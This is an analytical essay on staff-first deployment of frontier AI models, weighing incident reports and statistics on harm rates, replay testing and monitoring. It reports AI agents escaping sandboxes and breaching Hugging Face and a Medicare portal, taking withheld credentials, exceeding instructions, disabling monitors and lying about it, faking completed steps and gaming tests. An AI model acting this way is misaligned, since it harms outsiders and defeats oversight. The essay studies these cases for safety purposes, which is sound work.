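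The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck reached the internet, which the test environment was supposed to prevent, and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for solutions. They ran code on dozens of those servers and took some private data. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that Hugging Face warned the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. None of this improved the agents' scores, and most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's version of the test checked for.

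This was a failure of evaluation, with early signs in training runs that May. No employee was using the model for ordinary work, so the incident isn't evidence against dogfooding. But the research model reached Hugging Face's servers even though the company had no access to it, which counts against the assumption that a model can't hurt outsiders who don't have access.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails the company uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe. This supports staff use only if staff get a version with those guardrails. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, which also made it harder to steal.

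### The breach of the Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in Australia after a much more ordinary request. It had been asked how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the agent had difficulty finding the figure and gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, took internal files, credentials and statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

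The model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach "during internal training and evaluation", while Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) places it during training. Either way, OpenAI had set the task and no employee was waiting for the answer, so this wasn't a dogfooding failure either. But it is more relevant to staff use than the Hugging Face incident, because an employee could easily ask a model the same question on a normal working day. OpenAI had chosen such tasks to resemble what users ask.

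OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the breach 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had noted it by August 12, but the company did not tell the agency until September 10, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's public statement 18 days later included credentials among the things the model took.

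White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australia's parliament his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people. In retrospect, Kwon thought it would have been better to go directly to government officials. A company can warn its own staff about a new fault the same afternoon, but outsiders can't change a password or fix a vulnerability until somebody tells them, and they had no chance to make prompt notice a condition of taking part.

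Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports similar delays with two of those incidents, which OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. Six more cases, described by Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, arose while OpenAI was training and evaluating unreleased models. So far, the best-documented harm to outsiders from internal models comes from training and evaluation. This may be because staff use is safer, since a person is often there to notice when something looks wrong, or because companies search their training records more thoroughly than their employees' sessions.

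### Few users, close monitoring and fast withdrawal

Supporters of starting with staff can accept all of this and still argue that total exposure stays small, because the company can watch a small workforce closely and withdraw the model from it easily. Public release would also add users with bad intentions. OpenAI did act quickly once it understood what was happening at Hugging Face. It began stopping the evaluation on July 19, the day an alert prompted a proper investigation. It connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

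OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing. One team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not grasp how far such behaviour went. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on July 17, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI could monitor its agents and stop them, but for nearly eight weeks nobody used the monitoring to do so. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it published its account of the long-running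 model that had escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test and breached major AI platform*.

The number of users has also become a poor measure of exposure. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs, all inside one company. Staff use presumably involves far fewer runs, but an engineer who starts a hundred agents in a morning creates more exposure than a count of one user suggests.

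Kwon told parliament that OpenAI now reports incidents immediately and can intervene at once if its agents prove capable of unauthorised actions, and Gibson mentions new controls to block live internet access. Cutting off the internet probably protects strangers better than any amount of monitoring. This is easier in training, where a stored copy of a website can often replace the real one. It is harder in staff use, because tasks like organising the engineer's workshop require the agent to visit websites and write to people.

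*AI employees sound alarm*, a November report by Mills (2026) for the news site Axios, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, and that one option under discussion is to keep future ones for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many employees share this view.

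Anthropic's statement is compatible with the argument about total exposure, because use by staff alone can be much safer than public release and still be too dangerous. The argument compares staff use with release, but a stranger whose data an agent takes could reasonably ask why the company was using the model at all before it knew more about it. For much the same reason, METR wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely inside the company.

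Keeping models internal permanently would also be worse for outsiders. When staff use a model for six weeks before its release, outsiders bear the extra risk briefly and may get a safer product. If the model is never released, they bear that risk for as long as the company uses it. They might still benefit from the company's work with the model. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can use the result. But the company alone decides which benefits to share, and the people at risk have no say in that either.

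## Which users and uses staff cannot stand in for

How well a staff trial predicts what will happen in public use depends on how closely its users and uses match the public's. An AI company's staff represent the public well for some kinds of failure and hardly at all for others.

### How the mix of users sets the harm rate

Suppose we divide everyone who will use a model into groups. If group g makes up a share w_g of all users, and a fraction h_g of that group comes to harm in a given period, then the overall harm rate H is

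H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_kh_k

where k is the number of groups and the shares add up to 1. A staff trial measures the same kind of sum, but with each group's share of the workforce in place of its share of the public. The two sums can differ widely if the shares differ and some groups are at much more risk than others.

Suppose an AI system harms one in 1,000 people in a group that makes up 2% of the public, and one in 100,000 of everyone else. The rate for the whole public is then about three in 100,000, and two-thirds of the people harmed belong to that group. A trial in a workforce with nobody from the group would suggest a rate of one in 100,000, a third of the true figure.

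If the staff include a few members of a user group, the company can roughly estimate that group's harm rate by giving their results extra weight, as pollsters do with people they have undersampled. If the staff include none, the group's harm rate has no effect on the results, so any value fits them equally well. Children are the clearest case. An AI company employs no ten-year-olds, so extending the trial from six weeks to a year would only provide more data on adults. An engineer with a ten-year-old at home may guess well how a child would use the model, but the company can't use the trial to check that guess.

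The groups in the formula can also be types of use. If nobody on the staff asks the model for help with an asylum application or a newborn's fever, the company learns nothing from staff use about how the model handles those requests.

### How much 5,000 people can reveal

Even a perfectly representative workforce would be small. If each of n people independently has a probability p of coming to harm, the chance that the trial produces at least one case is

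1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a company with 5,000 staff has about a 61% chance of missing it because none of them experiences it (0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61). If the model is then released to one billion users, the harm would reach 100,000 people. The company would need about 30,000 staff to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once.

A company can use the same formula to work out how much it may conclude from a trial in which nothing went wrong. The usual approach is to find the highest harm rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p the answer is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a trial with 5,000 staff and no harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 600,000 people in a billion. With only 20 people the limit is about one in seven, as it was for the safety data on the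 drug that killed Ellen Roche. These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero.

Both calculations assume that people's risks are independent. Employees share an office, a codebase and a set of habits, so a fault that depends on one of these will tend to hit many of them or none. As a result, 5,000 similar people may provide no more evidence than a few hundred varied ones. The calculations also assume that every employee runs the same risk as the average member of the public. If staff are better protected, the company will miss the harm more often than 61% of the time. Somebody also has to recognise the harm within the weeks that the trial lasts, which is hard when the harm is something like a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot.

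### Failures that start with the model

The number of employees matters less when a failure comes mainly from the model's own behaviour. Whether an agent deletes the wrong files or works around a restriction depends mostly on the model and the task, so every action it takes is another chance to see the fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. That was only a sample of staff traffic, and one session can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. At 100 calls per session, the sample would contain 12 million actions.

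If those actions were independent and none went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in four million. They aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands its task at the start may act badly all the way through. Counting whole sessions gives a more cautious limit of one in 40,000. For a harm that depends on who the user is, the relevant count is the number of users, because an engineer who runs 100 sessions is still one person with one age and one state of mind.

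Another advantage of staff sessions is that they are real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model's belief about what a laboratory test is for can therefore make the results misleading. This problem mostly disappears when an employee needs a bug fixed, because the employee isn't testing the model.

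A model may still mistake some employees' genuine use for testing. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and genuine use, and it wrongly labelled about 5% of the genuine ones as tests. Many of those seemed to come from users informally trying out what the model could do, which employees presumably do a lot in their first days with a new model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns testing alignment and close monitoring of behaviour to internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" to external deployment. This division seems sensible, but a company that uses its internal stage to look for the model's own failures can't treat finding few problems at that stage as evidence about harms that depend on the public.

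### What people ask for outside work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of public use, used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% of use to more than 70%. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, according to National Review's report on the study, while about 10% asked for tutoring or teaching. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary based on 1.5 million conversations, classifies 11% of use as "expressing", mostly personal reflection, exploration and play.

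Published data on staff use look very different. The Anthropic employees who reported using Claude in 60% of their work were describing their jobs, and all 120,000 of the OpenAI staff sessions came from a coding tool. The contrast partly reflects what the companies chose to measure, since engineers also have health, housing and emotional problems. But employees whose colleagues may read their logs will probably take private worries to the public version at home.

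Users also differ from staff in age and circumstances. Adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages, according to Harvard (2025). By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. AI companies employ some people in their early twenties, but probably very few who are failing a course, looking for a first job or sharing a phone with their family.

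These differences are hard to correct for because the data on the public also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18, people who were not logged in and business accounts, as UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points out. Their study therefore can't supply the share of users who are children, and without that share the formula can't be solved, even if we know how often the model harms a child. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan because nobody had published that kind of evidence for the Global South. Its participants were digitally literate online pieceworkers who agreed to sell their chat histories, and two-thirds were men. They are probably closer to the average user in those countries than a software engineer in San Francisco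 is, but the paper does not claim that they represent any national population.

### Users in crisis

Some of the worst harms a chatbot can do require a user who is already in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

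ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. If the 2025 percentages still hold, about 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, and 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

In a workforce of 5,000, the same percentages would give seven or eight people a week with signs of suicidal planning and three or four with signs of psychosis or mania. Most of their conversations would probably go well, but suppose the model responds dangerously to one in 100 people who show signs of suicidal planning. Even if a different seven or eight employees were affected every week, a six-week staff trial would have only about a 36% chance of producing at least one dangerous response. Among a billion users, the same model would produce 15,000 in its first week.

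That calculation overstates how much a staff trial would reveal, because people in the middle of a psychotic episode are often not at work, and those who are have little reason to confide in a tool that their employer monitors. Doctors have a similar problem when they first give a drug to healthy volunteers.

OpenAI's percentages are uncertain. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, the false alarms alone would come to 0.1% of users, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. But the groups would be small in a population of a billion only if the true figures were hundreds of times lower, and lower figures would mean even fewer cases among staff.

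More recent figures are for bad responses rather than users at risk. In March 2026, Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 gave such responses in a filtered sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Per 100,000 responses, they found about 32 that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance, five that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and four that gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide.

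A company can test for these dangers even if none of its employees are vulnerable. OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians to write ideal answers and judge the model's responses, and built a test from more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version it replaced, which the public had been using since August 2025.

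OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases only after ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. GPT-4o's flattery had already caused trouble in spring 2025. If staff use had revealed the problem, the company would probably have added these tests sooner, although it may have had other reasons for the delay.

Such tests are better than waiting for an employee to have a crisis, but they don't supply the missing harm rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are not typical of real traffic. Test conversations also have to end, whereas someone in distress may return to the model every night for months. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable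 in long conversations, and research into making them carry over from one conversation to the next.

### Users who intend harm

An AI company's staff also probably includes few people who make a living from crime, such as romance scammers. Employees may still misuse a model, as in the insider cases that worry Stix and colleagues, but scammers differ from them in motive as much as in skill. A scammer will rephrase a refused request dozens of times because money depends on it, while an engineer idly testing the model will probably give up and go back to work.

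Red teamers fill part of this gap. Skilled ones may find a weakness faster than most criminals would, and the company can fix it before release. But they have to imagine what criminals want, and they stop when the contract ends. The number of successful attacks in a red-teaming exercise is also a poor guide to how many there will be in public, because the company decides how many attacks to commission. Nor can the company assume that the risks from different users are independent, since one person who finds a way around a safeguard can post it publicly for thousands of others to copy.

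OpenAI's data show that prompts that made earlier models misbehave can be a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave in public. The company keeps a collection of such prompts from real users, and GPT-5.4 failed on none of those about non-violent crime. Williams and colleagues used this result, and the relation between test scores and real rates for earlier models, to forecast 0.7 bad responses per 100,000. The real rate after release was 11.4, about 16 times higher. Not all of the requests that led to these responses came from criminals, since novelists and teenagers also ask about crime.

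### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can address much of this by testing a new model on conversations the public has already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations between the public and an older model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. The counts serve as a forecast, which the company can compare with real traffic after release.

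Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded employee traffic, so the people in the sample are members of the public who let OpenAI use their data. The new model that responds to the replayed conversations also has few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

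The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of ten in 100,000 might have appeared as 15 or about seven. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse. The rates here are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
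|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive, because the rate tripled and the method anticipated it. The forecast for emotional reliance is the most worrying for deciding who should go first. This harm depends heavily on vulnerable users, and the replay pointed to a slight fall, but the real rate rose to three times the forecast. Across all 20 behaviours, the study found no evidence that replay beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. Replay did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose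 rates changed most, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. The researchers revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before they looked at the results.

Replaying conversations cannot reliably detect rare faults. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.6 billion messages a day, a fault at that frequency would occur 13,000 times daily. Recognising a new kind of fault takes more examples than counting a known one. With a sample of 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. Even that assumed their search would find anything that appeared at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a replay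 of a million.

The method also needs existing users. A company without its own can use other people's conversations, but when Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A companion post by OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones but not much more.

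### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. If the new model could send the emails and change the files, the test might cause the damage it was meant to predict. The usual compromise is to invent the responses from any tool that would change something. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, checks customer-service agents this way before customers use them, and can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. This catches many faults quickly, but it doesn't test the agents' effects on the bank's real systems.

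OpenAI tried to make the invented tool responses more realistic in its replay of the 120,000 staff sessions. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions. When the second model had none of the extra material, the third picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model had all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, practically the same as guessing.

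OpenAI replayed past staff sessions to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company, and the replay suggested that it would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This weakens the case for giving employees a new model straight away, since a company can learn some of what they would find by replaying recent work. But the sessions all came from staff and reflect the tasks, code and habits of OpenAI's engineers, so the forecast applies to a hospital or a small business no better than a staff trial would. OpenAI treats the two methods as complements. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists this kind of replay, called deployment simulation, alongside monitoring of internal use.

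### Users who change with the model

In a replay, the new model answers messages that users wrote to the old one. Suppose a lonely man's old chatbot answered him politely and suggested that he call his sister, and the new one is warmer. In the replay, the new model writes a single kind reply to his old message, and nobody would find anything wrong with it. After release, he answers that reply, comes back the next evening and stops calling his sister. Eventually he writes messages that he would never have written to the old model, so no sample of past conversations, however large, can include them.

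Replay estimates new harm rates but keeps the old mix of users and conversations. A better model may attract people who had no use for the last one, or lead existing users to trust it with decisions they used to make themselves.

Williams and colleagues checked how much this mattered by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations as well as its predecessor's. Technical differences between the replay and the real product contributed more to the largest errors than the change in conversations did. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is good evidence for successive models that resemble each other, but the researchers warn against extending it to a sudden jump in what a model can do, which is when a company most needs the forecast. They also found little benefit in early attempts to simulate several turns of conversation,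 but a simulated user can only react as the simulator predicts.

Staff use has an advantage over replay here because employees adapt to a new model. Anthropic's staff supervised Mythos Preview less closely as it proved reliable, and a replay of their sessions with an older model would not have contained that change. The company can expect customers who run agents at work to relax their supervision similarly. It has far less reason to think it can learn anything about the lonely man from its engineers' growing trust in a coding agent.

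## What staff use of frontier models has caught and missed

If staff resemble the public mainly in using agents at work, their early use should reveal reckless behavior by agents but miss harm in private conversations. What companies have published roughly fits this, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the fullest account covers a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview

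Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version of a model as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. Staff could then use early versions in coding tools, sometimes in a mode that lets the agent act with fewer approvals. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving staff access.

During those hours, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They tested the model in many simulated scenarios, and ran a variant in which they suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. They checked whether it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. They also gave it a week's worth of real prompts from staff coding sessions, an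 early method similar to OpenAI's deployment simulation. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to steal either, even under pressure. The team found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

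### The incidents that followed

Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved versions earlier than the one it announced in April. One employee asked the model to prepare some code-related material, and it posted the material on a public page against the employee's wishes. A researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases the model obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld from it.

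The most striking incident came from a behavioural test rather than staff use. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out when an unexpected email arrived. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic lists this alongside incidents from ordinary work, so the list somewhat overstates what staff use revealed.

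Most of Anthropic's figures come from software that reviews records of internal use afterwards. They are upper limits, and they do not all count the same thing:

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | under 1 in 10,000 | completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | under 1 in 10,000 | completions |
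| Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 1 in 500,000 | completions |
| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | under 1 in 500,000 | completions |
| Breaking a rule and then trying to hide it | under 1 in 100,000 | interactions in internal testing |
| Clear cover-ups found by the automated review | under 1 in 1,000,000 | Claude Code transcripts |

A completion is a single model response, and a transcript records a whole session, which may contain hundreds of completions. Suppose a session has 100 completions and the model tries to get around a restriction in one completion in 10,000. If these attempts were independent, about 1% of sessions would contain one, and an engineer who ran 20 sessions a day would see one about once a week. The true figure is lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit on the rate and the attempts probably cluster in a few troubled sessions.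 But someone who uses agents all day can still notice behavior that is very rare per completion.

Anthropic doesn't give the total number of sessions, but finding even one clear cover-up at a rate below one in a million implies that the software reviewed more than a million transcripts. Anthropic's standard simulated audit covered 2,300 sessions, so rare faults had far more chances to appear in staff use.

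Employees themselves mostly reported milder problems. Their clearest complaint about the final version was that it kept trying when an obstacle should have made it stop and wait for a person. They had also complained about earlier versions' dense, jargon-filled writing and needless refusals of research tasks. Staff gave the model realistic work, and automated review caught many of the problems, including cases in which the model planted flaws in software and then presented them as flaws it had found. These cases happened inside a sandbox, and Anthropic never saw the model do this to software in actual use.

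A few outside partners also had the model early, and none reported a serious incident. This is weak evidence that the model behaved better for outsiders, because a small pilot would often miss faults this rare and partners can't report what they don't notice. If Anthropic had relied on the outside pilot alone, it might have concluded that the model had no serious fault.

### Why the check missed the worst behaviour

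The worst behaviour appeared in long sessions on networked computers, and the 24-hour check included too few of these. In a later review, Anthropic explained that the software that plays the user cannot easily simulate a very long session convincingly, and that it takes many such sessions to find a rare fault. Under the deadline, the team also concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic now plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier version of each model to find technical problems before the real check begins.

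More time and better software would help with these problems. It is harder to resolve the conflict between keeping the test group small, which limits the exposure of the company's systems, and seeing varied use. When the wider workforce used Mythos Preview, it encountered outages, missing credentials and badly configured sandboxes, and it tried to get around restrictions most often in those conditions. Test designers could imitate these conditions now that they know about them. Widening access in steps would ease the conflict, but each step would still expose more of the company's systems.

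Anthropic also had some warning before staff began using the model. Its monitoring of training had found loosely similar shortcuts, but the company could not tell whether they would carry over to real work. Only staff use showed how serious such behaviour could become. Across training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every observed case, it was trying to finish its task.

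Anthropic changed the training at several points in response to what it learned, and reports no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. When it gave that version to partners, it urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. It also built new tests that continue real sessions in which a model had behaved badly. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model would look safer than it was on these tests if it misbehaved just as badly but in different situations.

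### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model in 2026 was similar. The persistence that let the model disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry, also caused problems. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. In one task it tried to recover other systems' private solutions after a security check had blocked it, and wrote openly that it was getting around the check. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so safeguards that judged one action at a time were not enough.

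The model's most visible failure, the unauthorised public posting, happened during an evaluation, not during staff use. Earlier models had given up on posting the result, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour. OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite the posting. One was by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge, so a rival's model used the discovery even though the model that made it was restricted to staff.

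After pausing access, OpenAI found that models whose scores improved on the tests it built from these failures also behaved more safely in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. Short laboratory tasks would have been unlikely to expose this weakness.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the cases they missed, the model could not find something it had been using, so it searched other running machines and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Another security team might rate that as more severe. The replay is also only a rough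 comparison, because a model doesn't always misbehave the same way twice. But several weeks after staff got the model back, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so companies also need limited, monitored use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for taking the model offline and for a candid report, but did not find the failures especially surprising. If outsiders could foresee them, OpenAI might have found some of them with longer laboratory tests, before any employee had access. This is easier to say in hindsight, and OpenAI built its better tests from what it had seen the model do. OpenAI doesn't report the number or rate of incidents, so we can't tell how many of the failures would have appeared only in real work.

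### Later models

Anthropic promised to repeat the check for later models, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal deployment and a detailed description of how the company monitors internal use. The report also argues that catastrophic harm from the forms of misalignment Anthropic considers most relevant is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. That is a strong reason to test models before staff start using them, rather than assume the internal stage is safe.

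Anthropic has also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk. It described the risk from misalignment as "very low" in its June system card for Mythos 5, and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents prerelease testing largely as a success, in which the models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The system card still covers behaviour in pilot use separately, as the contents of Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. These sources do not establish that staff caught a serious fault in Mythos 5.2 that earlier tests had missed,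 so the case for staff use still rests mainly on Mythos Preview.

The new models make evidence from real work more valuable. In 43% of simulated audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tools found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far to correct the audit's results.

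OpenAI's published misalignment reports fit the pattern less well. The company began publishing them in September 2026 under a voluntary framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six cases. Twenty-seven times during training, an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra left notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, left notes in training about concealing its mistakes from the person overseeing it. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026).

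Many of these cases come from training and evaluation, and Anthropic calls training the most abundant source of data on a new model's behaviour. Much of what people credit to early internal use may therefore come from reading training records, which a company could do without giving any employee access to the model.

The clearest examples from ordinary internal work are the two October cases in which agents weakened monitoring. On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and may have followed that instruction too literally. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, and told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software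 with monitoring switched off, and had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI disclosed the two cases within about two and a half weeks, much faster than most of the earlier ones. But according to Fortune (2026), it had begun rolling out Astra by early September, so the Astra incident came too late to warn the model's first customers. Internal use can still reveal faults after release, but that supports continued monitoring, not giving staff access first.

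### Failures that surfaced after release

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of outside users. The chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model, told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose during a conversation of about two hours that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Other users reported threats and insults. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers outside the tone it had designed, and that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Within days, it limited conversations to five turns.

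Microsoft also reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Employees who tested the search engine by asking it search questions would therefore rarely have had conversations long enough to reveal the problem. Even thorough tests of this kind could have missed it, because some of the public were instead looking for company or trying to provoke the system.

Someone may have noticed the problem before the launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, drew attention to a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the Bing chatbot, and the company had tested earlier versions in India. If the complaint was about a version of the same system, a member of the public had reported a similar fault more than two months before launch. It isn't publicly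 known whether the people responsible for the launch read the complaint.

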